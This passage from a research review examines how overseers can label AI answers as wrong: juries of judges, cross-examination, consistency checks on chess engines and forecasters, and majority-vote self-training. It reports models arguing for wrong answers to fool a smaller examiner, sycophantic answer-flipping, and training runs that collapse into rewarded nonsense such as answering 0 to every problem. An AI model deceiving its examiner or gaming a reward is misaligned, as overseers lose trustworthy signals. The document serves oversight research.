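Juries of copies of one model gain little from extra members, as with the Claude Sonnet 4 panels. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a single Qwen3-1.7B judge scored 46.3% on a test of judging, and a jury of five copies scored 48.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining votes may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that, for panels of different models, established methods with access to the correct labels still closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

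*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and others, argues that researchers have barely studied the human judgements on which alignment training depends. The five bottlenecks it identifies are biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of the expertise needed to verify an answer.

### Recording a search that found nothing

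The table shows how much less likely an answer is to be wrong after a search finds no flaw in it. The figures are for the batch in which 30% of the answers are wrong, assuming the search never raises a false alarm.

| Chance that the search finds the flaw in a wrong answer | Share of unrefuted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% (ten checks, one false step in 1,000) | 29.8% |
| 50% | 17.6% |
| 80% | 7.9% |
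| 94% (ten checks, a quarter of the steps false) | 2.4% |

In the first row, ten clean checks lower the chance of error from 30% to 29.8%. If the overseer recorded every unrefuted answer as right, 297 of the 300 wrong answers would become false passes. Training would then reward the policy for long, fragile arguments, because they are the hardest to refute.

The overseer should therefore record "no flaw found" as a separate result, along with the number of steps checked, how the overseer chose them and how fragile the argument was. An answer should count as a pass only if the search would probably have found an error had there been one. Otherwise it should stay unlabelled.

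A developer may still want to discourage arguments that nobody can check, and could give them a lower reward, as Li and colleagues do by making the debater lose. That penalty is for the form of the argument, and the answer may well be right, so the penalty should not go into the data as a "this is wrong" label.

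## Cross-examining the model that gave the answer

An overseer who cannot find the faulty step in an argument can ask about other things that would have to be true if the answer were right. In cross-examination, an examiner (a person or a model) asks the model that gave the answer these questions and looks for replies that cannot all be true. Unlike in a debate, no critic argues for the other side. The examiner needs to recognize a contradiction but does not need to know the right answer.

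The method relies on a false claim conflicting with true answers the same model would give to separate questions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports this pattern in questions about scientists, where models could state each relevant fact correctly and still fail a question that combined them.

### A false claim and three questions

Suppose a model writes that the 1919 eclipse expeditions confirmed Einstein's general relativity by measuring that the Sun bends starlight by 0.87 arcseconds. The examiner extracts two claims, that the measured value was 0.87 and that it supported general relativity. It then puts three questions to three fresh copies of the model, none of which has the original answer in its context.

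The first question is how much the Sun should bend light grazing its edge according to general relativity, and the reply is about 1.75 arcseconds. The second is what Newton's physics predicts, and the reply is about 0.87 arcseconds. The third is which prediction the 1919 teams said their measurements supported, and the reply is general relativity's.

These replies cannot all be true if the teams measured 0.87, because that figure matches the prediction they rejected. The contradiction alone does not show which statement is false, but the examiner flags the original answer because it conflicts with three replies that are consistent with one another. A follow-up question about the values the teams reported could confirm that the answer is wrong.

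### The 2023 experiments

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model examine another. The examiner read a claim and wrote questions about it, the other model replied, and the examiner could ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. The examiner then declared the claim correct or incorrect.

The experiments used 1,000 questions from each of four sets of factual questions. The table shows the results when GPT-3.5 both answered the questions and did the cross-examining, with each verdict decided by the majority of three examinations. The last column shows the results of a simpler method, asking the model whether it was sure.

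| Question set | Claims that were wrong | Flag precision | Catch rate | Catch rate of "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19.1% | 86.6% | 75.8% | 25.2% |
| TriviaQA | 22.8% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 17.9% |
| Natural Questions | 46.7% | 82.3% | 76.1% | 29.1% |
| PopQA | 54.4% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 35.7% |

The precision on PopQA is high partly because more than half of the claims were wrong. The figures imply that the examiner flagged about 15% of the right claims. With the same error rates on the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, the examiner would produce 252 correct flags and 105 false alarms, for a precision of 71%.

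Some of the flags probably had little to do with contradictions. GPT-3.5 gave no clear verdict in 14.8% of examinations, and the researchers counted these as flags. These made up a large part of all flags, since the examiner flagged only about a third of claims. An examiner may also use facts from its own training to flag a false claim.

Cohen and colleagues credit much of the method's success to the follow-up questions. With GPT-3 in both roles, F1 on Natural Questions was 78.0 for the full method and 68.3 without follow-ups. But the full method takes a majority vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups also used a single examination, nearly all of the difference comes from the voting.

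### Questioning current models

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a broader kind of questioning on recent models. The answering model supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The examiner picks the weakest one and asks for a better justification, then accepts the answer, rejects it or asks again, for up to 12 turns. An answer passes if the examiner accepts it and the answering model never changed it.

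*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports a test in which GPT-5.4 answered 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini cross-examined it. Of the 45 wrong answers, 2 passed, as did 83 of the 153 right ones, so 83 of the 85 answers that passed were right. But if an overseer flagged every answer that did not pass as wrong, only 43 of the 113 flags (38%) would be correct, compared with 23% for flagging at random. This examiner is useful for choosing answers to trust, but much less useful for producing "this is wrong" labels.

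The method can also fail completely. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 examined Claude Sonnet 4.6 and passed 32.1% of the wrong answers but 25.0% of the right ones. J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, was about −0.07. Training on labels with a negative J makes a policy worse. The true value could be close to zero, but the labels would still be useless. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro examining, J was about 0.37.

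Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku questioned the claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. An overseer can detect this failure only by comparing the accuracy of the answers that passed with the accuracy of those that did not. That requires knowing some of the correct answers, although they describe the failure as a warning sign that needs no ground truth.

### Choosing the examiner and its questions

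A model is poor at cross-examining its own answers. When Sonnet 4.6 played both examiner and answerer in a single response, it accepted every answer until the researchers required at least one challenge. With that requirement, the answers that passed were 13.6 percentage points more accurate than the rest. The difference was 29.1 points when Haiku examined Sonnet under a similar requirement.

Persistent questioning also matters. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite asked Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 1.9 rounds of questions, and 9.3% of the answers that did not pass were wrong. With GPT-5.5-pro as examiner, the average was 14.3 rounds, and 20.0% of the answers that did not pass were wrong. The second set-up also allowed up to six attempts per question, so the better examiner may not explain the whole difference.

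Another choice is what the answering model can see. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the model saw its claim and its earlier replies, which made it easier to keep a false story consistent. Fresh copies, which see neither, cannot do this, but they also lack the context of the original question. The examiner therefore has to specify which experiment, date or quantity it means. Otherwise, two true replies about different things can look like a contradiction.

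The examiner can also write its questions in advance or adapt them to the replies. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fixed both the questions and the expected replies before questioning began. Their program breaks a model's explanation into short statements and turns these into yes-or-no questions. In one case, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner was donating items for auction and a Sikh guest was handing out flyers. The model answered that the Sikh guest was the one "giving". That implies that donating items is not giving, so the program asks the model whether donating items is giving.

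Fixing the expected reply first stops the examiner from reinterpreting the explanation to fit whatever the model says next. Human raters gave the top score to 45.0% of the program's questions, compared with 38.3% of those a language model wrote unaided. The test used only 20 starting questions and an older model, and it measured the questions' quality, not how many wrong answers they caught.

### Holding a debater to one meaning

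Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to their debates in 2019 because dishonest debaters kept changing what their words meant. In their example, a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four. The debater says that three lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. Depending on which count the opponent disputes, the debater lists either 2, 3 and 5 for the first or 5 and 7 for the second. Each count is correct under some meaning of "between", but together they include 5 twice.

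Their rule lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, which has not seen the later turns of the debate, and quote the reply to the judge. Here the debater asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers no, the second part is false, because only 7 remains. If it answers yes, the two parts overlap and do not add up to five. If copies give different answers, the judge sees the inconsistency.

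In theory, with ideal debaters, cross-examination extends the problems a judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. Barnes and Christiano could not copy their human debaters, so they returned to the earlier point in the debate, had the debater commit to a meaning and replayed the debate from there. They worried that training with this rule might be unstable, because each debater would gain by being unpredictable to the opponent's copy of the model while still agreeing with its own copies.

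The rule does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It can establish what every step means, but the opponent may still not know which step is false.

### When adaptive questions keep their force

When an examiner bases each question on the previous replies, a dishonest model can steer the questioning away from its error. For example, if a conference schedule has a clash in the afternoon, the model can keep raising interesting problems about the morning until the examiner runs out of time.

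*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes reserving a fixed chance in each round for a reference check, one with a known probability of exposing a false claim whatever the model says. For the schedule, the organizer lists every requirement before the questioning starts and draws one at random. The other questions can follow the conversation. The chance that a false claim survives a round is then at most

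1 − c × λ × ρ

where λ is the chance that the round uses the reference check, ρ is the chance that this check exposes a false claim, and c is the chance that the person carries it out correctly.

Suppose the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks one, so ρ is 0.01, and c is 0.9. If every question is a random check, the organizer needs 332 passed rounds to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. If half are follow-up questions instead, the organizer needs 665. The follow-up questions may find the clash sooner, but they add nothing to the guarantee.

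Stronger reference checks need far fewer rounds. A standard test for checking the product of two matrices catches a wrong result at least half the time, and five passed tests are enough in the paper's example.

For most claims about the world, ρ is unknown. Nobody has a complete list of the facts that a claim about the 1919 eclipse must agree with, so an overseer cannot calculate how strongly surviving ten questions supports the claim. This protocol also rejects a claim by default if the reviewer runs out of rounds, and an overseer should not record that rejection as a "this is wrong" label.

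### False stories that hold together

Cross-examination can miss a false answer when the model's other false replies are consistent with it. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that in about 80% of the false passes, the model had also given a false reply to at least one question. In one examination, the model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners and, when questioned, replied that three edges meet at each. Both are true of a cube, but an octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each. Asking how many faces it has might have exposed the error, because a solid with eight corners and three edges at each has six faces, and an octahedron has eight.

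A model can also defend a false answer deliberately. In two tests, researchers told Sonnet 4.6 the right answer and instructed it to argue for a wrong one. The examiner, Haiku 4.5, accepted 6.1% of these wrong answers in one test and 9.1% in the other, where researchers also told Sonnet that the examiner was a smaller model. Nobody had trained Sonnet to fool the examiner, so these rates could be much higher after such training.

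### Contradictions that do not show an error

A model can be right about its original claim and still contradict itself, because it is unsure of the related facts. Suppose it answers each related question correctly 90% of the time. After three questions, there is a 27% chance that at least one reply is wrong. After seven, about the number that GPT-3.5 asked on average, the chance is 52%. Asking more questions therefore catches more errors but also causes more false alarms.

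Leading questions can create contradictions too. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a coherent argument for a wrong option after the models had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers, and the small Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. Telling a model that it had written the argument raised the rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points. An examiner that misquotes a model's earlier words could also lead it to abandon a correct answer.

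Whether a changed answer suggests an error depends on the model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), a simulated user disagreed with models about arithmetic. Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without showing any work, and it abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, so flagging every answer it changed would be worse than flagging at random.

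Their results also suggest some precautions. On moral questions, models changed their answers about 40 percentage points more often when they were unsure at the start, so an examiner should measure that uncertainty before treating a change as a sign of error. Huang and Zhang also repeated each exchange without the user's objection, which showed how often the model would have changed its answer anyway. Pressure made models more likely to say "no" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the wording, so an examiner should ask each question in two versions, where the same view requires a "yes" in one and a "no" in the other.

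### Training on the flags

A policy trained to avoid contradictions can do so without becoming more accurate. In the eclipse example, it could correct the 0.87 or start saying that general relativity predicts 0.87. Either change removes the contradiction and earns the same reward. It could also give replies too vague to contradict each other.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a similar choice in a method that trains models to behave as they say they will. If a model's stated rule does not match its behaviour, training can change the behaviour or relax the rule. Either change is acceptable when the goal is an accurate self-description, but a factual claim must also match the world.

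A developer could ask the cross-examination questions to a frozen copy of the model from before training, so that the policy cannot earn reward by changing the replies. The policy could still learn to make claims that fit the frozen copy's mistakes, and the examiner would flag the policy's answer if it corrected those mistakes.

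## Checking related answers for contradictions

A cross-examiner writes questions for one answer at a time. An overseer can also work out in advance which answers must agree, ask the model all the questions, and have a program check thousands of answers for contradictions at once.

Fluri and colleagues give the general rule. Suppose that whenever inputs satisfy a relation P, their true answers must satisfy a relation Q. If a model's answers to such inputs violate Q, at least one is wrong. The overseer only needs to be able to check P and Q. For example, if P is "one question is the negation of the other", Q is "the two probabilities add up to 1".

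### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tested the rule on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Under the rules of chess, some of these ratings must match. A given player's rating must stay the same when a board without pawns or castling is rotated, or when either side plays its only legal move. It should also stay the same after the engine's own recommended move, because the rating already assumes the best play.

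| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White deliver checkmate. An amateur who could not judge the move can still see that the two estimates contradict each other.

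The number of contradictions found also depends on how the tester looks for them. A genetic algorithm that kept altering positions to make the contradictions larger found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling, but fewer differences above 0.05. Giving the engine eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

### Forecasts and legal decisions

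Language models gave contradictory answers much more often. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and of its opposite, the sum differed from 1 by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs. Its answers strongly violated Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), in 58.8% of tests.

For 78 of 1,560 suspects in a test on bail decisions, GPT-3.5 denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Another model predicted whether a court case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers reworded the one fact it gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped.

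Newer models still contradict themselves when they answer related questions in separate chats. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models linked questions about future events. When each question went to a separate chat, almost every model broke almost every consistency rule in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions came in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. An overseer looking for contradictions should therefore ask each question in a separate chat.

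### Measuring the size of a contradiction

Two forecasts that should add up to 1 but add up to 1.01 are barely worth flagging. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure how bad a contradiction is using the idea of arbitrage, a set of trades that makes money whatever happens. They calculate how much better a consistent set of forecasts would be guaranteed to score.

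Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.5. Lowering each by 0.05 removes the contradiction. The table adds up the Brier scores of the two forecasts, where lower is better.

| | Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 | Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| A happens | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |
| A does not happen | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

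The consistent pair scores 0.005 better whatever happens, so the overseer can tell before the outcome that the original pair was worse. In their experiments, Paleka and colleagues instead use the logarithmic score, which puts the guaranteed gain for this pair at about 0.01. They count a check as failed if the gain is at least that large. The logarithmic score is stricter when forecasts are close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the guaranteed gain is about 0.057.

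Paleka and colleagues based ten kinds of check on this measure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the simple negation check on more than half of the pairs.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) extends the idea to a whole set of forecasts. A Dutch book is a collection of bets, placed at someone's stated probabilities, that is sure to make a profit. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would land in one range, 38.33% for the neighbouring range, and 81.67% for the two ranges together, although the first two figures add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bet a third of a unit on each of the narrow ranges, and a third against the combined one, would gain 0.011 units whatever the stock did.

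Adding questions that linked two stocks or several days exposed more contradictions, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, points out that checking a set of probabilities for every possible contradiction is NP-complete, so for large sets of linked claims the tester has to check small groups instead.

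### Consistency and accuracy

Models with fewer contradictions tend to be better forecasters. Paleka and colleagues compared each model's contradictions with its Brier score on questions with known outcomes. For all ten checks combined, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the question set and the measure. The best single check tested whether P(A) × P(B given A) matched P(A and B), and its correlation reached 0.92. Some other checks did not predict accuracy. On questions made from news articles, the models that did worse on the negation check were, if anything, slightly better forecasters.

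Some of this correlation arises because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 with the same Brier scores. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy across 15 models, but the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

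These correlations can help someone choose between models, but they don't identify which of a model's forecasts are wrong, as a label must. The size of a contradiction helps somewhat with this. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, combined forecasts from four models, each of which answered some of the linked questions. Making the forecasts consistent improved the Brier score by 0.054 in the quarter of cases with the largest contradictions and made no measurable difference in the half with the smallest. This is partly a mathematical consequence of the method, since the guaranteed gain grows with the square of the contradiction. The overseer still has good reason to ignore small contradictions, which are very common. When Kotawala combined newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 97.8% of the sets of mutually exclusive outcomes contained some contradiction.

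Contradictions can also reveal faults that other tests of confidence miss. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. The same models looked well calibrated, meaning that they were right about 80% of the time when they were 80% sure.

### Deciding which answer to blame

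A contradiction proves that at least one answer in a set is wrong, but training usually requires a label for each answer. The simplest policy is to flag the whole set. The number of false alarms then depends on the size of the set.

We can randomly divide the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, into sets. If every set containing a wrong answer produces a contradiction, which is a generous assumption, the check flags all 300 wrong answers and every right answer that shares a set with one.

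| Answers per set | Right answers flagged | Flag precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 210 of 700 | 59% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 357 of 700 | 46% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 532 of 700 | 36% | 0.24 |

Flagging pairs gives the same J as the labeller from the first example, so a policy could learn from those flags. With sets of five, the flags are barely better than chance. In practice, many wrong answers will not produce a contradiction, which lowers J further.

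Sometimes the size of a contradiction shows how many answers must be wrong. In one of Kotawala's examples, four forecasters each gave the probability that a different sector would produce the year's largest AI stock market listing. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.5. At least two of them must have been too high. If only one had been too high, the other three could have added up to at most 1, and all four to at most 2.

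Another approach counts how many violated relations each answer takes part in. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so these forecasts can't both be right. Suppose the overseer also asks about a margin of at least 3%, and the model gives 0.52. The 0.40 now conflicts with both of the other forecasts, which are consistent with each other, so this method would label the 0.40 as wrong.

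Counting violated relations is reasonable if the forecasts go wrong independently. But if the 0.50 and the 0.52 both rest on the same outdated poll, the 0.40 may be the only good forecast of the three, and counting would wrongly flag it. Counting is also biased against answers that take part in many relations. A right answer with ten neighbours, each wrong 10% of the time, will be in one violated relation on average, so an overseer should compare the share of violated relations rather than the number.

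When two answers contradict each other, the overseer can also ask both questions again and label whichever answer changes as wrong. This catches random slips but not mistakes that the model makes every time. Fluri and colleagues found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong contradictions between answers to paraphrased questions. Re-asking also labels a correct answer as wrong when the model usually gets the question wrong but happened to get it right the first time.

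Moving two contradictory forecasts to their midpoint avoids having to decide which one is wrong, but it can make an accurate forecast worse. In the election example, the smallest change that removes the contradiction moves both forecasts to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the change makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right.

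Yuan and colleagues compared several of these repairs on forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the web. A model wrote an average of about six related questions for each of 1,587 questions. The table shows how much each repair changed the Brier score and the contradictions; negative values are improvements.

| Repair | Brier score | Probabilities that should add up to 1 | Probabilities in the wrong order |
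|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the set consistent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| GPT-5.1, told to reconcile the set | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| A smaller model, trained to reconcile the set | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse, so it must often have changed the wrong forecasts. The trained model did best because it could read the reasoning behind each forecast and because Yuan and colleagues had trained it on questions with known outcomes. Without the reasoning, its improvement in Brier score shrank to 2.7%. So the best method in this comparison for finding which forecasts were wrong needed known outcomes for training, although it could then work on questions whose outcomes weren't yet known.

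When answers are either right or wrong and the overseer can check only some of them, the overseer can check one answer from each contradictory pair. If that answer is wrong, the overseer flags it, and if it is right, the other answer must be wrong and is flagged instead. Every check therefore yields one certain "this is wrong" label, whereas checking answers at random in the batch of 1,000 would yield one only 30% of the time.

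### When the relation does not hold

These checks assume that the answers have to agree. In one paraphrase pair used by Fluri and colleagues, the first question is whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of exports "by 2035", and the second is whether they will do so "before 2035". A reader who takes "by 2035" to include that year could give the two questions different probabilities without contradiction. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but accept that they may have missed some bad ones.

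Language models now write most of these related questions, which makes it more likely that many such mistakes will go unnoticed. Yuan and colleagues had a second model screen the questions, and it rejected 35 of 404 sets that were supposed to cover every outcome exactly once. The researchers then read 50 approved sets of each kind and found no mistakes, so the true error rate for each kind is probably below 6%.

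If the assumed relation between answers is false, both the contradiction flag and the repair can be wrong. Kotawala proves that repairing forecasts to make them consistent improves their expected Brier score if the relation is true, but can make it worse if it isn't. In the experiment, the repair helped with negations, "A and B" questions and sets of exclusive outcomes. It did not help with "A or B" questions, which Kotawala attributes to some of them having resolved in ways that broke the assumed relation.

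### Answers that are consistent and wrong

False answers pass every check if they are consistent with each other. Suppose a model's answers all wrongly assume that a candidate has dropped out of an election. The model will give a tiny probability to a win, a smaller one to a large win, and nearly 1 to a defeat, and no program will find a contradiction. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Paleka and colleagues note that a model can also pass several of their checks, including negation and paraphrase, by answering 50% to every question.

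Training against contradictions therefore carries the same risk as training on the flags from cross-examination: the policy may just make its mistakes match.

Prompting can cause a mild form of the problem. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and on Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. Paleka and colleagues used the arbitrage measure to correct a model's forecasts automatically. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. One reason is that the guaranteed gain is small and applies to the set of forecasts as a whole. In the example with 0.6 and 0.5, if A happens, the forecast for A gets worse and only the forecast for not-A improves.

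The experiment by Yuan and colleagues separates the two effects more clearly. Their training rewarded accuracy on known outcomes and penalized contradictions. Without the penalty, the Brier score improved by 9.7% instead of 9.3%, a difference well within chance, but contradictions fell less, by 52% for sums and 37% for orderings. The penalty therefore made the forecasts more consistent but did not account for any of the gain in accuracy. The related questions were not essential either, since a version given ten attempts at the same question still improved by 8.9%.

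Improving accuracy does seem to improve consistency somewhat. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a paper on measuring coherence without labels, reports that Chandak and colleagues found that training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced contradictions on the benchmark by Paleka and colleagues.

Dragonevskiy trained small models directly against an opponent that looked for profitable bets. Contradictions between claims and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration prevented the collapse. In a model with 7 billion parameters, contradictions nearly vanished, but the model was also almost completely certain about most items, so some of its consistency came from overconfidence. The training did not reduce made-up facts.

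A more hopeful line of work uses consistency to draw out knowledge a model already has. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model labels a set of questions, a program resolves the contradictions among the labels, and the model trains on part of the set before relabelling the rest. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that methods of this kind have matched training on true labels, and proves that they succeed when the model's starting beliefs are already close to the truth. If most of a model's answers are right, the procedure can use them to correct the few that are wrong, but on a subject where most are wrong, it would change right answers to agree with them.

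## Using disagreement between repeated answers as the label

Consistency checks need several questions whose answers must agree. With only one question, an overseer can ask the model that question many times, treat the most common final answer as right and flag the rest as wrong.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this vote as a training reward. At each step, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 mathematics problems, and a program groups them by final answer. Solutions with the most common answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The labels take almost no extra compute, because this kind of training already samples each question many times. Like answer-first judging, the method works only when a program can tell whether two answers match.

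### What voting corrects and what it cannot

Voting removes mistakes that the model makes only occasionally. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these from mistakes that the model usually makes. On a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the chance that one sample is right and m the number of samples. If ρ is above 1/2, then

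chance that the vote is wrong ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

If ρ, the chance that a single answer is right, is below 1/2, the same bound applies to the chance that the vote is right. The same happens with juries of human judges, but the effect is stronger with more votes. With 101 samples, the vote is right about 98% of the time when ρ is 60% and 2% when it is 40%. Taking more samples makes it easier to identify the model's usual answer, but the votes alone are not enough to tell whether that answer is true.

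With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common for the vote to pass it. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other wrong answers 20% of the time. The vote passes the most common wrong answer and flags the other 55% of samples. Only 20 of every 55 flagged samples are wrong, so flag precision is 36%, compared with 65% for flagging at random. The vote flags every right answer and less than a third of the wrong ones, so J is about −0.69. If the model instead gave the right answer 45% of the time and the leading wrong answer 35% of the time, every label would be correct.

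In this case, voting over more samples lowers accuracy. A single sample is right 35% of the time, a vote over 32 samples about 26%, and a vote over 64 about 18%.

### Wrong majorities on hard questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting hurts in this way. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond at least 64 times. Voting over 64 samples was less accurate than taking a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. An overseer who looked only at average accuracy would miss this harm, because large gains on some of the other questions raised the average slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

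Trusting only large majorities did not solve the problem. On the questions where samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's most common answer was right more often on the questions where its samples agreed least.

Both models were weak on these questions, since guessing among four options would give 25%. When models reason before answering, their majority answer is wrong less often, but their wrong answers match more often. For *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) collected 74,944 samples on five tests, including answers from two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off. The table shows the chance that two independently drawn wrong answers to the same question are identical.

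| Test | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 37.9% | 50.9% | 29.7% | 48.7% |
| AIME | 14.1% | 26.3% | 9.6% | 19.3% |
| AMC | 21.8% | 25.3% | 16.3% | 59.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.0% | 77.1% | 60.9% | 74.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.1% | 74.8% | 59.0% | 77.1% |

The chance rose in all ten comparisons. A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both versions had made at least two errors. The chance rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these questions.

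Reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting improved overall accuracy about as much with reasoning as without it. For an overseer, this means fewer questions have a wrong majority, but the level of agreement is a weaker warning of error on those that do.

Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none reliably beat a plain vote. With Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the final answer was a sign that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but that it was wrong when reasoning was on.

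### Collapse under training

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model during training for matching the most common of its repeated answers drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not the answer is right.

Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of the leading answer by 1.5. In the example with shares of 45%, 35% and 20%, the wrong answer makes up 98% of the samples after ten rounds, and the right answer 1.3%. After fifteen rounds, the right answer makes up less than 0.2%, and only about one in 18 groups of 32 samples contains it. Once every sample agrees, the model learns nothing more from the question, so it keeps making the mistake.

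The policy can also earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two of their three training sets, MATH and past AIME problems, training on the vote matched the best accuracy they got with true answers. On the harder DAPO set, accuracy on other tests rose for about 400–600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also led to collapse.

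In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems in the same way. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering 0 to every problem and receiving full reward. On a problem about how much sugar a solution needed, its reasoning reached the right answer, 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer. The model could still solve the problem, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

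A model can also settle on an answer other than 0. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base settled on 1. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

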